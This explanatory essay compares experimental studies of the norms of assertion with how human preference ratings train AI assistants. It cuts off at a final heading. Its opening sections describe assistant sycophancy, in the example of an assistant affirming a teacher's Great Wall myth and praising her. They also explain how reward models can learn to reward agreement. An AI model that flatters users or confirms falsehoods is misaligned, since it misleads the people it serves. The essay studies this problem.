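# Whether truth or other features drive human ratings of what AI should assert

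## The question, and how ratings of assertions are collected

Developers train AI assistants partly on the judgements of raters, people who score AI answers or choose between them. For example, raters read two or more answers to the same message and mark the one they prefer, and the assistant then learns to write answers of that kind. Suppose a primary-school teacher tells an assistant that she plans to open a lesson with her favourite fact, that an astronaut on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. This is a myth, because the Wall is far too narrow. A rater has to choose between two answers. One tells her in a single curt sentence that the claim is false and that she shouldn't teach it. The other praises her opening, agrees about the Wall, and adds two ideas for a classroom activity.

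A rater who picks the correction may not have chosen it for its truth, and one who picks the friendly answer may still care about truth. The answers also differ in warmth, length and usefulness, and the rater may not know the facts about the Wall. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that choices of this sort are part of the reason assistants show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Philosophers have an older, related dispute about human speakers. When ordinary people judge that somebody should say something, they may be responding to whether it is true, to how good the speaker's evidence is, or to something else, such as manners.

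### What "truth drives the rating" can mean

The weakest claim is that truth correlates with higher ratings. This could hold even if no rater ever checked a fact. People who know a subject often write about it more clearly, so a rater who rewarded only clear writing might still reward mostly true answers. Correlations can also make raters seem to care less about truth than they do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three public collections of rater choices and reports that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating of the user on average. A taste for flattery could produce this pattern, but the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate, so a rater who wanted only accuracy would produce some of it too.

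A stronger, causal claim is that changing only whether the statement is true changes the rating. Testing this in the teacher's case would require a second answer that is just as friendly, long and encouraging, but tells her that the Wall is not visible from the Moon. If raters score this answer higher than the friendly false one, the difference is due to truth.

Strictly, any effect of truth on ratings is an effect of what raters believe is true. A rater who shares the teacher's mistake will mark the correction down as an error, whatever the Wall's actual width. Experimenters who use invented stories can avoid this problem by telling participants what is true, but raters of AI answers usually have no one to tell them. People could therefore respond strongly to truth in stories and still give AI ratings that barely reflect it.

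It is also hard to change whether a statement is true without changing anything else. Nobody can know something false, so making a statement false also means the speaker no longer knows it. It may also turn a helpful remark into a harmful one. An experiment can therefore show that changing the truth changed the rating without showing which consequence of the change raters minded.

The strongest claim is that truth has priority, meaning that raters favor truth whenever it conflicts with another feature. Truth can have a causal effect on ratings without having priority. For example, a rater might take one point off for the falsehood about the Wall but add three for the encouragement. Priority also depends on the quantities involved. People who prefer a slightly brusque correction to a flattering falsehood may not prefer the truth when it is devastating and the falsehood is trivial.

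### Four rules for asserting

An assertion is a statement that presents something as being so. *Assertion*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts telling someone that there is beer in the fridge, which is an assertion, with asking whether there is any, wishing for some, or ordering someone to put one there. An AI answer usually mixes assertions with other content. The friendly reply to the teacher contains a false assertion, a compliment and two suggestions, and the rater gives one verdict on the whole reply.

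Since Timothy Williamson's work of the 1990s, many philosophers have looked for a single rule of the form "assert something only if ...". In *Truth and assertion*, Marsili sorts the main candidates into four kinds, which require that the speaker know the claim, that the claim be true, that the speaker have a justified belief in it, or only that the speaker believe it. The knowledge and truth rules are factive norms, meaning they allow only true assertions, since one cannot know a falsehood. The two belief rules are non-factive norms, which allow some false assertions. The knowledge rule is the most demanding, because anyone who meets it also meets the other three.

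Marsili distinguishes the factive rules from the non-factive ones with a story about Francesca, who keeps an inherited rock collection in a very secure safe. A friend asks whether she owns any meteorites, and she replies that she has a tiny one at home. She doesn't know that thieves emptied the safe that afternoon. Her reply is an unlucky assertion, false but made on good evidence, which the factive rules forbid and the non-factive rules allow.

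This story alone can't tell the knowledge rule from the truth rule, or justified belief from mere belief. For that one needs a lucky assertion, which is true but made on poor evidence. Suppose that Baba, on the way home, forms a hunch for no reason at all that Francesca's meteorite has gone, believes it, and tells a passing acquaintance so. Baba is right, by accident. Each rule then gives its own pattern of verdicts:

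| Assert something only if ... | Kind of norm | Francesca's unlucky assertion | Baba's lucky assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| you know it | factive | forbidden | forbidden |
| it is true | factive | forbidden | allowed |
| you believe it with justification | non-factive | allowed | forbidden |
| you believe it | non-factive | allowed | allowed |

This is why experimenters are interested in both kinds of case. They collect assertability judgements, which are people's judgements about whether an assertion should, or may, be made. If people followed one of the four rules and nothing else, their judgements about an unlucky and a lucky assertion would show which rule it was.

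Defenders of the factive rules reply that Francesca did break the rule, but reasonably, so nobody should blame her, and we call her remark acceptable because we are excusing it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we can't tell from an intuition alone which kind of judgment it is. A participant who calls the remark "fine" might mean that it broke no rule, or that it broke one forgivably. Everyone agrees that morality, prudence and etiquette also govern what we say, and the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig has argued that our intuitions typically concern whether a remark is appropriate all things considered. If so, we need further work to get from them to a verdict about truth. The same problem arises in interpreting the rater's judgment of the two answers to the teacher.

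*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a truthful AI system, which makes only true statements, from an honest one, which makes only statements it believes. It recommends truthfulness as the target, because it is unclear what it means for an AI system to believe something, and because a system under strong incentives to make false statements could pass a test of honesty by coming to believe them. An evaluator can check a statement about the Great Wall without determining what the system believes. But because perfect truthfulness is impossible in practice, the paper proposes a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard is somewhat closer to the justified-belief rule than strict truthfulness is, because it allows falsehoods that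 no current system could have caught.

### Two readings of "should"

Many of the story experiments ask what a character *should* say, but "should" can refer to what the rules allow or to what is wise. For example, a chess player may be about to move her bishop to a square where her opponent can take it for nothing. The rules permit the move, but it is a terrible one, and a friend who told her she shouldn't make it would be giving sound advice without accusing her of cheating.

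On the permission reading of "should" (called deontological in the literature), whether an act should be done depends on whether it follows the rules. On the success reading (called teleological), it depends on whether the act achieves its aim. Marsili likewise defines a rule as setting a condition for an act to be permissible, and an aim as setting a condition for it to succeed. Checkmate is the aim of chess, but no rule requires players to make only moves that lead to checkmate.

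Whether Francesca should have made her remark depends on which of the two readings is meant. If the aim of asserting is to say something true, she failed, and in that sense she should not have said that she had a meteorite at home. If the question is whether she was allowed to say it, given everything she had reason to believe, the answer may well be yes. Two people could therefore answer a "should" question differently while agreeing about everything in the story. This matters in practice because Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, found that most people take "should say" to concern what is in the speaker's interest.

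Marsili thinks truth is the aim of assertion, a standard of success, and not its rule. His test is whether someone careful and competent can try to meet the standard and fail. Such a chess player can try to checkmate and fail, but can hardly try to move a bishop diagonally and fail. A careful speaker can try to tell the truth and fail, which makes truth look like an aim. The test is suggestive, but speed limits are a difficulty for it because they are rules, and a driver with a faulty speedometer can do her best to obey the limit and still break it. Marsili claims only that the test gives provisional evidence, and in a later reply to the philosopher John Turri, he accepts that the debate remains open.

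Kneer and Marsili's *The truth about assertion and retraction* draws a similar conclusion from the experimental evidence as a whole, that truth is a standard for successful assertions but not a condition on permissible ones. Graham (2023) takes a similar position in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, arguing that the best assertions express knowledge but permissible ones need less. Turri's 2017 review, *Experimental Work on the Norms of Assertion*, disagrees with all of them and concludes that knowledge is a central norm of assertion.

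Raters of AI answers face a different question. They are asked which answer is better, not whether either is permissible. A rater might think both replies to the teacher acceptable, or both unacceptable (the curt one because it is rude, the friendly one because it is false), and a forced choice would not show which. This is closer to the success reading, like being asked which of two chess moves is stronger without first being asked whether both are legal. But chess has an agreed way of winning, while an answer to the teacher could succeed by informing her, by encouraging her, or by getting her lesson planned before Monday. Unless the instructions settle which of these counts, each rater has to decide.

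A rater can prefer the friendly falsehood without endorsing a non-factive norm, one that doesn't require assertions to be true. She may believe the assistant should not have agreed about the Wall, but still find its answer more useful overall than the other one.

### Stories and preference labels

The story method comes from experimental philosophy and psychology. Participants read a short scenario and then judge what a character should say, either by answering yes or no or by using a scale. In the best-known scenario, devised by Turri, a watch collector named Maria owns too many watches to remember and relies on a very accurate inventory. A guest asks whether she has a particular Rolex, and the inventory lists one. One group reads that the inventory is right, and another reads that it is wrong this time. Both groups then answer whether Maria should say that she has the watch. Because the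 two versions differ only in this respect, a difference between the groups' answers is good evidence that the truth of the statement affects the judgement. In other studies, participants also rate whether the statement is true, moral, rational, polite or legal, so researchers can compare how well each rating predicts the judgement about what to say.

The method assumes that competent speakers know the rules of asserting roughly as competent players know the rules of a game, so their judgements are evidence of what the rules are. Its weakness is that it is artificial. Participants know something Maria does not, their answers have no consequences, and the scenario contains only the features the experimenter chose.

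A preference label records that a rater preferred one AI answer to another. Developers of AI assistants collect these labels in large numbers to improve their products, not to test theories. The raters have traditionally been crowd-workers, who do small tasks online for pay. The answers they compare are full-length and differ in dozens of ways at once, so the comparisons are far more realistic than the watch story, but they make it much harder to isolate the effect of truth.

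Sharma and colleagues describe how developers usually use labels to train an assistant. Developers generally start by training a language model on examples of the kind of answer they want. They then use the labels to train a second model, the reward model (also known as a preference model), which scores an answer to a given message. Training adjusts the reward model so that preferred answers tend to score above rejected ones, using a formula that converts the gap between two scores into a probability of preference. The reward model can then be used in place of raters in the next stage, which involves more answers than they could read. The assistant answers many messages, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Preference training is the general name for training an AI system to produce answers that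 raters, or a reward model, score highly.

In the teacher's case, suppose most raters pick the friendly answer because of its classroom activities. The label doesn't record why they chose it. A reward model trained on the texts and these labels may therefore come to give higher scores to lesson ideas, compliments, length, or agreement with what the user just claimed, since the winning answer had all of these. If it scores agreement higher, the assistant will learn to agree more, even though no rater wanted it to confirm a myth.

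An assistant's behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what raters prefer. Sharma and colleagues point out that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the mix of messages used in training and on the reward model, among other details, and some developers now get part of their preference judgements from AI systems instead of people. An assistant that tells the teacher she is right about the Wall might do so because raters liked agreement, because the reward model predicted their preferences wrongly, or because of the human writing on which it first trained.

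## Story experiments that vary truth and evidence

Turri's watch story produced the first major experimental result about assertion, and much of the later work is an attempt to build on that result or explain it away. In the story, Maria knows that her watch inventory is imperfect but extremely accurate, and it lists a 1990 Rolex Submariner. In the 2013 experiment, as Graham describes it, over 80% of the participants who read that the inventory was wrong about the Rolex answered that Maria should not tell her guest she had one, compared with only 3% of those who read that the inventory was right.

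This result was awkward for critics of the knowledge rule, who had mostly relied on their own intuitions. Some had written that there was no intuitive sense in which a reasonable false assertion is improper, but most participants apparently disagreed. Turri reports in *Objections and Replies* (2016), a chapter of his book on the subject, that the pattern survived several changes to the story, such as raising the stakes or having the inventory say that Maria did not have the watch, so that she would be making a denial. Asked to explain their answers, a strong majority said that the truth of the statement mattered more than Maria's evidence.

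One variation fits this less well. Instead of answering yes or no, participants chose Maria's reply from a range between a definite yes and a definite no. When the inventory was wrong, very few chose the flat claim that she had the watch, and the most common choice was that she "probably" had one. Turri treats this as a sign of how subtle ordinary judgement is, since "probably" is true relative to Maria's evidence. But the participants knew she had no such watch. If they had only wanted her to say what was true about her collection, they would have picked "I don't have one". They seem to have also considered Maria's position and how strong a claim her inventory supported.

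The original experiment shows that truth changed the answers to the "should" question, but not whether participants objected to the falsehood itself or to Maria's lack of knowledge. Turri, in *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion* (2015), therefore varied knowledge directly. Each of 193 people read one of four short stories about Mallory. In one, she runs a coffee shop and a customer asks whether the coffee is from Colombia. The story said either that Mallory knows it is or that she doesn't know whether it is. When she knew, 94% agreed that she should say the coffee was Colombian (or make the equivalent statement in the other stories), compared with 4% when she didn't know.

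This result is less informative than its size suggests. Somebody who "doesn't know whether" the coffee is Colombian most naturally has no opinion about it, and then all four rules would forbid her to say that it is. Turri anticipated this objection and ran two more experiments with the coffee story. In one, both versions stated that Mallory believes the coffee is Colombian. In the other, both stated that she has evidence that it is. The gap remained large: on a six-point scale, average agreement was 5.50 with knowledge and 2.53 without it when she believed the claim, and 5.69 against 3.19 when she had evidence. But some evidence may not be enough, and neither experiment gave the Mallory who lacked knowledge both a belief and good grounds for it. A justified-belief rule would therefore predict roughly the same numbers. The experiments count against mere belief as the standard, but they don't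 really favour knowledge over justified belief.

### The stopped clock

In *The norm of assertion* (2018), Kneer got quite different results with other stories. In the first, June is at a station, on the phone to a friend who asks her the time, and the platform clock shows 5.30. In one version the clock works. In another it stopped weeks ago but happens to be right, and in the last it has stopped and the actual time is 4.18. The second version is what philosophers call a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier. June has good reason to trust a platform clock, so her assertion isn't lucky in the sense of the previous section, but many philosophers would say that she doesn't know the time, because she is right only by accident.

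The two stopped-clock stories are a good test of whether truth matters, because June sees the same clock face and has the same reasons in both. 95% of participants said she *should* say it was 5.30 when she was right, compared with 65% when she was wrong. Kneer asked other participants whether it was appropriate for June to say so, or whether she was permitted to, and agreement fell only from 93% when she was right to 85% when she was wrong.

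His second experiment gave nearly the same figures. In its story, Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car, because she has driven a Buick for years. She has replaced it without his knowledge, either with another American car or with a Mercedes. The share of participants saying that Bob should tell his wife that Jill drives an American car fell from 100% to 65% when the new car was a Mercedes, while the share calling it appropriate fell from 97% to 90%. Across the two experiments, the truth of the claim raised agreement by 30 to 35 percentage points on the "should" question, and by 7 or 8 points on the questions about appropriateness and permission.

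Even on the "should" question, about two-thirds of participants endorsed a claim that only 3% called true. In Turri's experiment, fewer than one in five did so. Both researchers asked about "should", so something in the stories, not that word, must explain the difference. Turri's replies, discussed below, give some idea of what it was.

In Kneer's third experiment, participants read a story in which Julie tells her husband that there is yoghurt in the fridge. They rated on seven-point scales whether she should say so (or whether it was appropriate), whether it was true, whether she knew it, whether she was justified in believing it, and whether anyone could reproach her for saying it. Kneer then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether a change in the story shifts one rating by changing another. If the false version lowers the assertability rating only because it makes Julie seem less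 justified, the effect of the story should vanish once the analysis holds the justification rating fixed. The effect did vanish, and none of the other ratings mediated it.

The analysis has two weaknesses. First, Kneer varied the story, not how justified Julie seemed, so participants who had already decided that she shouldn't mention the yoghurt might have rated her justification lower to match. Second, Julie is careless as well as wrong in the false version, where she bought sour cream because she wasn't paying attention. That version got lower assertability ratings than the others (still above the middle of the scale), but one can't tell whether people were reacting to the falsehood or to the inattention. The clock and car stories are better evidence on truth because they keep the speaker's conduct the same.

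In their review, Kneer and Marsili report that Kneer replicated the basic findings in 2021 with speakers of American English, German and Japanese. All three groups tended to accept false claims when the speaker had good evidence. The range of languages is useful because most of the other experiments here used Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Kneer and Marsili also write that Kneer's participants rejected true assertions made on poor evidence. That is slightly too strong for the 2018 paper, because its poor-evidence story, set at an airport gate, leaves out whether the speaker was right.

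### Asking what Maria was permitted to say

Reuter and Brössel directly tested lucky assertions in *No Knowledge Required* (2019). They also revisited the watch story and raised two objections. First, a person who knows that her inventory contains mistakes may not be fully justified in relying on it, so the story should leave that sentence out. Second, "should" allows the success reading, so the question ought to be whether she was permitted to speak.

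Their first study crossed these two changes, with 213 participants. In their version, Maria consults an electronic database and has already told her guest that she has the watch. With the sentence about errors left in, 18.5% said that she should tell her guest this and 68.5% said that she shouldn't (the rest picked "other" or "don't know"). When the question was whether she *was permitted* to tell her guest, 76.9% said yes. With the sentence about errors removed, 62.5% said that she should tell her guest. With both changes, 87.8% said that she was permitted to.

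Participants also wrote down their reasons. Some who had read about the errors and said no explained that Maria couldn't be certain without checking the collection. They were objecting to her evidence, although their answers would count in favour of a truth rule.

The second study compared false statements backed by evidence with true statements that lacked it. In the unlucky version of one story, Maria says that her Rolex is in her safe, where she recently saw it, but a burglar has taken it. In the lucky version, she has forgotten buying the watch and says that it isn't in the safe, which is true only because of the burglary. Among participants who read the unlucky version, 90.9% said Maria was permitted to say what she did, compared with 25.6% for the lucky version. For a pair of stories about whether a friend would be at a costume party, the figures were 81.0% and 17.1%.

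The justified-belief rule predicts this pattern, and the truth rule predicts the opposite. But these numbers overstate how sure people were about the lucky assertions. Only 48.8% said outright that the forgetful Maria was not permitted to speak, and another 25.6% chose "don't know". Just 37 of the 87 participants in the watch study gave the expected answers to two follow-up questions, about whether her statement was true and whether it was justified. The contrast was sharper among those 37, which is reassuring, but many people seem not to have taken the stories as the researchers meant them. Forgetting is also an unusual way to have poor evidence, and a hunch like Baba's about the meteorite would be a more ordinary one.

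Marsili and Wiegmann tested the ambiguity of "should" by asking people what they had meant by it. According to Graham, they first repeated Turri's experiment almost word for word, and 180 of 202 participants (89%) said that Maria should not claim the watch. Half of these 180 could then tick any of three reasons: 91% ticked that she would fail in her intention to tell the truth, 10% that she would violate the norms of conversation, and 2% that her guest would suffer bad consequences. The other half had to choose between two statements. In this group, 64% chose the statement that she would fail in her intention without violating a rule, and 35% chose the statement that she would fail in it and also violate a rule.

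These answers support the success reading, but less clearly than the 91% might suggest, because a participant who thinks speakers are obliged to tell the truth would also agree that Maria fails to tell it. Participants may also have taken "norms of conversation" to mean manners, such as not interrupting people. The forced choice is the better measure, and there more than a third of those who said no thought Maria would be breaking some rule.

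Marsili and Wiegmann next looked for a question that people would take to be about permission. They reasoned that once someone has acted, it is pointless to advise her on how to reach her goals, but one can still say that she acted improperly. They therefore rewrote the story so that Maria has already answered her guest. Of those asked whether she should have told her guest that she had the watch, 82% agreed. Of those asked whether she should *not* have told her guest this, 73% disagreed. In total, 155 of 200 people (77.5%) found the false claim acceptable. In three further stories, about coffee, a car and a concert, around 90% did.

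The table collects the results for a false claim about the watch. The figures for Marsili and Wiegmann are those that Graham gives.

| Question about Maria's false claim | Study | Share accepting the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Should she tell her guest? | Turri, 2013 | under 20% |
| Should she tell her guest? | Marsili and Wiegmann | 11% |
| Should she tell her guest? (errors mentioned) | Reuter and Brössel | 18.5% |
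| Should she tell her guest? (errors not mentioned) | Reuter and Brössel | 62.5% |
| Was she permitted to tell her guest? (errors mentioned) | Reuter and Brössel | 76.9% |
| Was she permitted to tell her guest? (errors not mentioned) | Reuter and Brössel | 87.8% |
| Should she have told her guest? | Marsili and Wiegmann | 82% |

### Turri's replies

In the first reply to Kneer, *Revisiting Norms of Assertion* (2018), Turri points out that Kneer offered different kinds of answer to different questions. Participants answered yes or no when asked whether Bob should say that Jill drives an American car, but chose between "really knows" and "merely believes" when asked whether he knew it. Earlier research had found that the second format makes people less willing to credit someone with knowledge, so the gap between Kneer's two sets of answers might come from the options alone.

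To check this, Turri ran the story of Jill's car again with both kinds of option for both questions. When the new car was German and the options were plain, 93% said that Bob should say it was American, and 60% said that he knew it was. When the options contrasted appearance with reality ("actually should" against "only thinks he should"), the figures fell to 22% and 2%. The two judgements rise and fall together when the options match, so a good part of Kneer's case against the knowledge rule depends on using different kinds of option for the two questions.

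Kneer's case against the truth rule still holds, because it never depended on the knowledge question. Turri analyzed only participants who had correctly answered that Jill did *not* drive an American car. When given plain options, 93% of them still said that Bob should say she drove one, a higher percentage than Kneer found.

Turri would reply that plain options let people answer from Bob's point of view, and that the contrasting options correct for this. But the dispute is about whether Bob's point of view should count. On a justified-belief rule it matters most, so options that discourage people from adopting it are not neutral between the rules. "Only thinks he should" also naturally describes a man with wrong information, whether or not he has broken any rule. Participants could not answer that Bob was entitled to speak and had bad luck.

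In the same paper Turri accepts Kneer's comparison of "should" with "permitted" as initial evidence that the two differ, and calls it tightly matched. He also denies that he ever proposed a rule without exceptions. Parents should pay attention to their children, he says, but they don't typically violate this by sleeping. On his view knowledge is *a* central norm of assertion, which shows up as a strong tendency in people's judgements. Such a tendency is compatible with a fair number of false assertions that people judge acceptable, so the disagreement is smaller than the papers' titles suggest and his view is harder to refute.

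In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* (2021), Turri objected that Reuter and Brössel had wrongly called their story almost identical to his. In their story, Maria has already spoken, the database is "malfunctioning", one version says that this was "unbeknownst" to her, and participants have three possible answers instead of two. He then ran a preregistered repeat of his original experiment with 210 participants, using the exact text but removing the sentence about errors for half of them. Removing it made no difference. When the inventory was wrong, 18.8% said that Maria should say she has the watch, compared with 92.7% when it was right.

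On this point Turri seems to be right, and his critics' data support him. Marsili and Wiegmann had also dropped the sentence about errors from the version they repeated, and 89% of their participants still said no. In Reuter and Brössel's study, where acceptance rose from 18.5% to 62.5%, the version without that sentence also added the word "unbeknownst". Readers of the car story are also told that Bob is not aware of what has happened, and their acceptance of a false claim under "should" is high too. A reminder of the speaker's ignorance may well lead readers to judge from the speaker's point of view. This is a guess, because none of these experiments varied that reminder alone, but it would also explain why Kneer and Turri got such different answers to the same question.

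The 2021 experiment kept the word "should" throughout, so it doesn't challenge the larger finding that most people accept the false claim when asked about permission. Reuter and Brössel's permission question changed both the verb and the tense, so the size of their effect is hard to attribute to either change. But the larger finding doesn't depend on their story. Kneer had changed the verb but not the tense, Marsili and Wiegmann changed the tense without using the word "permitted", and both studies found high acceptance.

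A second experiment in the same paper raises a more serious problem for the critics, who treat justification as depending on the speaker's evidence, whatever the facts turn out to be. Turri gave 399 people the original watch story and asked whether Maria's evidence, which was the same in every version, justified her in *saying* that she had the watch. With plain options, 98% said that it did when the inventory was right and 40% when it was wrong. With options that contrasted "actually does justify" and "only seems to justify", the figures were 83% and 10%.

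If people call a speaker less justified because her claim is false, the finding that justification predicts assertability doesn't show that truth is irrelevant, since truth could affect assertability ratings partly by affecting justification ratings. This is a fair criticism of Kneer's mediation analysis. It is weaker as an argument for a truth rule, because asking whether something "justifies her in saying" a claim is nearly the same as asking whether she should say it, and is ambiguous in the same way. When Turri asked with plain options whether the evidence justified Maria in *thinking* that she had the watch, 71% said yes even though she didn't have it.

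Turri also objects that Reuter and Brössel's lucky and unlucky stories differ in too many ways to compare, since Maria affirms something in one and denies it in the other. That is true of the watch stories, but in the party stories Robert uses the same words in both versions to say that Jill is at the party, and the results are much the same. The comparison is still imperfect because only the lucky version involves forgetting, but the change from a claim to a denial can't have produced the pattern.

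### The excuse defence

Defenders of the factive rules can also explain the permission results the way they explained Francesca's remark, by saying that participants call Maria's claim permissible only because they are excusing it. Kneer and Marsili give the example of a friend who promises to pick you up from the airport and whose car breaks down on the way. He has broken his promise, but you would hardly hold it against him.

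Some evidence suggests that people do make this kind of substitution. Turri describes a study in which Brenda enters a baking contest that allows only natural sugar. She buys a packet labelled "natural sugar" that the factory has mistakenly filled with artificial sweetener. Nearly everyone said that nobody should criticise Brenda, and about half said that she hadn't broken the rules, although she had. When the question was whether she had *unintentionally* broken the rules, nearly everyone said yes. Turri calls this excuse validation, in which people avoid an accurate answer that sounds like blame but give it when the wording removes the blame.

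He found the same with an assertion. A dealer cheats Robert by selling him a 1904 silver dollar altered to look like one from 1804, and Robert tells his dinner guests that he owns an 1804 silver dollar. About half the participants denied that Robert had made a false statement. This suggests that people can be reluctant to call an innocent falsehood false, which complicates collecting ratings of truth. But it doesn't show that a false statement breaks a rule of assertion. The baking contest has a written rule about sugar, while the experiments are meant to settle whether there is a rule against innocent falsehoods.

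To test whether excuses explained the permission results, Marsili and Wiegmann asked the 155 people who had accepted Maria's claim whether she had violated the rules of conversation inadvertently or had not violated them, given her reasons for believing what she said. Graham reports that 139 of them (90%) chose the second answer.

The result is striking, but the first option was badly worded. For many participants, choosing it amounted to agreeing that Maria should have told her guest about the watch *because* she violated the rules of conversation. People might have avoided the option just because that is such an odd reason.

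Marsili and Wiegmann later improved the test, after a referee worried that the phrase "rules of conversation" was too philosophical. They asked participants to choose whether Maria should not have told her guest about the watch or whether it was permissible for her to do so. Seventy-six per cent chose "permissible". Of these, 74% said that her responsibility was to answer on the evidence available to her, so she did the right thing. The other 26% gave the excuse defence, saying that her responsibility was to say the truth but that she was excusable for getting it wrong.

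Multiplying these percentages together shows that about 56% of all participants thought Maria was right to go on her evidence, and about 20% thought she had failed in a duty to tell the truth but had an excuse. Another 20% or so said she should not have made the claim but, when asked, gave a reason that fits the success reading. The remaining 4% or so may have meant that she broke a rule without excuse. So perhaps a quarter of participants judged as a truth rule requires, and over half judged by her evidence. The excuse defence describes a minority, larger than the 10% in the first test, but it can't account for the majority.

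Kneer and Marsili also point out that excuse validation usually affects about half of participants, while acceptance in the permission studies is well above that. And people often say that the speaker *should have* made the false claim, which goes further than excusing her. Nobody says that Brenda should have used artificial sweetener. Their appeal to Kneer's yoghurt story is less convincing. They take excuses to be ruled out because the reproach ratings didn't explain the assertability ratings, but in the version where Julie was wrong, she had been inattentive and so had less of an excuse.

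They also complain that defenders of factive rules accept favorable results and explain away unfavorable ones. When most participants said that Maria shouldn't claim the watch, the defenders counted this as support, but when most said that she was permitted to, the defenders attributed this to participants making excuses for her. The complaint has some force, although the two explanations can be consistent if there is independent evidence about when people are making excuses. Turri proposed tests to find such evidence, but the results mostly went against him when others applied the tests to assertion.

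### Which speakers lose credibility

All of these studies depend on how participants understand a few words. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) avoided much of this difficulty by studying how much listeners continue to trust a speaker. Earlier research had shown that confident speakers are more persuasive than hesitant ones, but confidence can damage their reputation when their information proves unreliable. It was unclear whether listeners punish confident speakers for being wrong or for lacking good evidence.

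In one experiment by Kneer and Marsili, speakers who confidently made false but well-supported claims did not lose credibility. In another, speakers who confidently made true but poorly supported claims lost some. Kneer and Marsili argue that a justified-belief rule predicts this pattern and that factive rules can hardly account for it.

The findings agree with the permission studies, and they can't be an effect of how people read "should". But listeners have a practical reason to trust people with good evidence, whatever the rules of assertion are. Someone who consults a good source and is wrong once through bad luck will probably be right next time, while someone who guesses correctly probably won't. A listener could therefore think the unlucky speaker broke a rule against falsehood and still prefer to ask her again. The experiments are good evidence about what makes people trust a speaker,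 but weaker evidence about what they think speakers may say.

### Truth for success, evidence for permission

Kneer and Marsili's view that an assertion needs truth to succeed, but only good evidence to be permissible, would reconcile the two sets of results. They also suggest why the rule for speakers might be laxer than the goal. Traffic regulations exist to prevent accidents, but they require things drivers can control, such as keeping to a speed limit, rather than forbidding accidents themselves. A rule about evidence would similarly require something speakers can control, in order to get more true statements overall.

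This explanation fits much of the evidence. It explains why most people say both that Maria *should not* claim to own a watch she doesn't own and that she *was permitted* to claim it. It also fits the answers people gave when asked what they had meant, and the results from Kneer's stopped-clock stories, where changing only the actual time affected judgements of what June should say far more than judgements of what was appropriate or permitted.

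Turri once held a similar view. According to Graham, Turri argued in 2014 that knowledge was the standard for good assertions and reasonable belief the standard for permissible ones, but gave this up when the work on excuse validation persuaded him that people were merely excusing reasonable falsehoods. Graham thinks the later tests remove Turri's reason for giving it up. That seems right, although about a quarter of participants still reason as Turri came to think everyone did.

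This account also has problems. If "should" meant success, few people would have said that June should give the wrong time or that Bob should misdescribe Jill's car, but in Kneer's experiments about two-thirds did. People evidently switch between readings depending on how the story is told. Defenders of the reconciliation can therefore attribute any "should not" to the success reading and count any "may" as a judgement of permission, which gives them some of the same freedom they object to in the excuse defence. Only the follow-up questions guard against this, and most of the studies didn't ask them. In a later statistical study by Turri, truth predicted "should" judgements even after he controlled for practical considerations such as how rational the assertion was, which is hard to explain if participants were only giving Maria advice.

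Researchers also disagree to some extent about what success consists in. Kneer and Marsili say it is truth, while Graham says it is knowledge, because people usually speak to pass on what they know. In the case of the stopped clock that happened to be right, June says something true that she arguably doesn't know. Ninety-five per cent thought that she should say it, and only 38% thought that she knew it. This favours truth, but Turri criticised exactly this kind of comparison, in which one question has plain answers and the other has contrasting answers, so part of the gap may come from the way Kneer asked.

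## Studies that measure stakes, morality and politeness alongside truth

A false statement usually has other faults, such as misleading the person who asked, embarrassing the speaker later, or getting her into trouble with the law. When most of Turri's participants said that Maria should not claim to own the Rolex, they may have been thinking of one of these faults rather than the falsehood itself. The philosopher Peter Pagin raised this possibility in 2015. As Turri quotes him, the judgements that seem to favour true assertions may "actually track moral considerations" rather than anything specific to assertion.

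Kvanvig (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, notes that everyone in the dispute accepts breaking a rule of assertion as legitimate when somebody's life is at stake. Kvanvig thinks this admission has deeper consequences than other philosophers have noticed and limits the arguments one can use to support one rule over another. It also makes the experiments harder to interpret, because a verdict about Maria may combine several considerations.

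Turri thinks there is a "should" specific to assertion, and he explains it with a chess example. A player who can checkmate her opponent should, in one sense, make the move, but in another sense she shouldn't if the opponent is a child who would be devastated by the defeat or a mobster who reacts violently to losing. If people judge assertions by a similarly separate standard, truth should still predict their judgements after accounting for prudence, morality, manners and the law.

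### The neighbour and the prosecutor

In *The test of truth* (2013), the paper that introduced the watch story, Turri first tested whether prudence affects what people think Maria should say. His earlier experiments had asked whether Maria should *tell her guest* that she had the watch, and a participant might think that hosts in particular owe their guests the truth. He therefore removed the dinner party and asked only what Maria should *say*. All 105 participants read that the inventory was wrong. In one version a neighbour asks about the watch out of idle curiosity, in another an insurance appraiser asks in order to value the collection, and in a third a federal prosecutor asks as part of an investigation.

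If people were looking after Maria's interests, more of them should have said that she should not claim the watch when the prosecutor was asking. The shares who said this were 71% for the neighbour, 65% for the appraiser and 74% for the prosecutor, which shows no trend. But each group had only about 35 people, so the real difference between the neighbour and the prosecutor could be nearly 20 percentage points in either direction.

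Turri then asked 100 new participants to rate whether Maria should say she has the watch, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), and varied who asked her and whether the inventory was right. When the inventory was wrong, the average was −0.48 with the neighbour and −0.84 with the prosecutor. When it was right, the averages were 2.28 and 2.24. Truth therefore changed the average by almost three points, while the questioner changed it by about a third of a point at most, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

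In the first of these experiments, Turri also asked participants whether the truth about the collection or Maria's evidence had mattered more to them, and 71% chose the truth. Because these were the only options, the result is little help in judging whether prudence or manners mattered. A participant who had said no because giving a prosecutor false information is dangerous would probably also have chosen "truth".

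Another problem is that Turri's stories told participants whether the inventory was right. Stakes usually affect what we are willing to say because we might be wrong. For example, someone who is fairly sure that a cake contains no nuts might say so to a friend who dislikes them, but check the packet first for a friend with an allergy. Turri's participants had no such risk to weigh. The experiments therefore show that the questioner's identity makes little difference to people who know the answer, but not how much evidence people think Maria needs before she answers a prosecutor.

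### Stakes when nobody knows the answer

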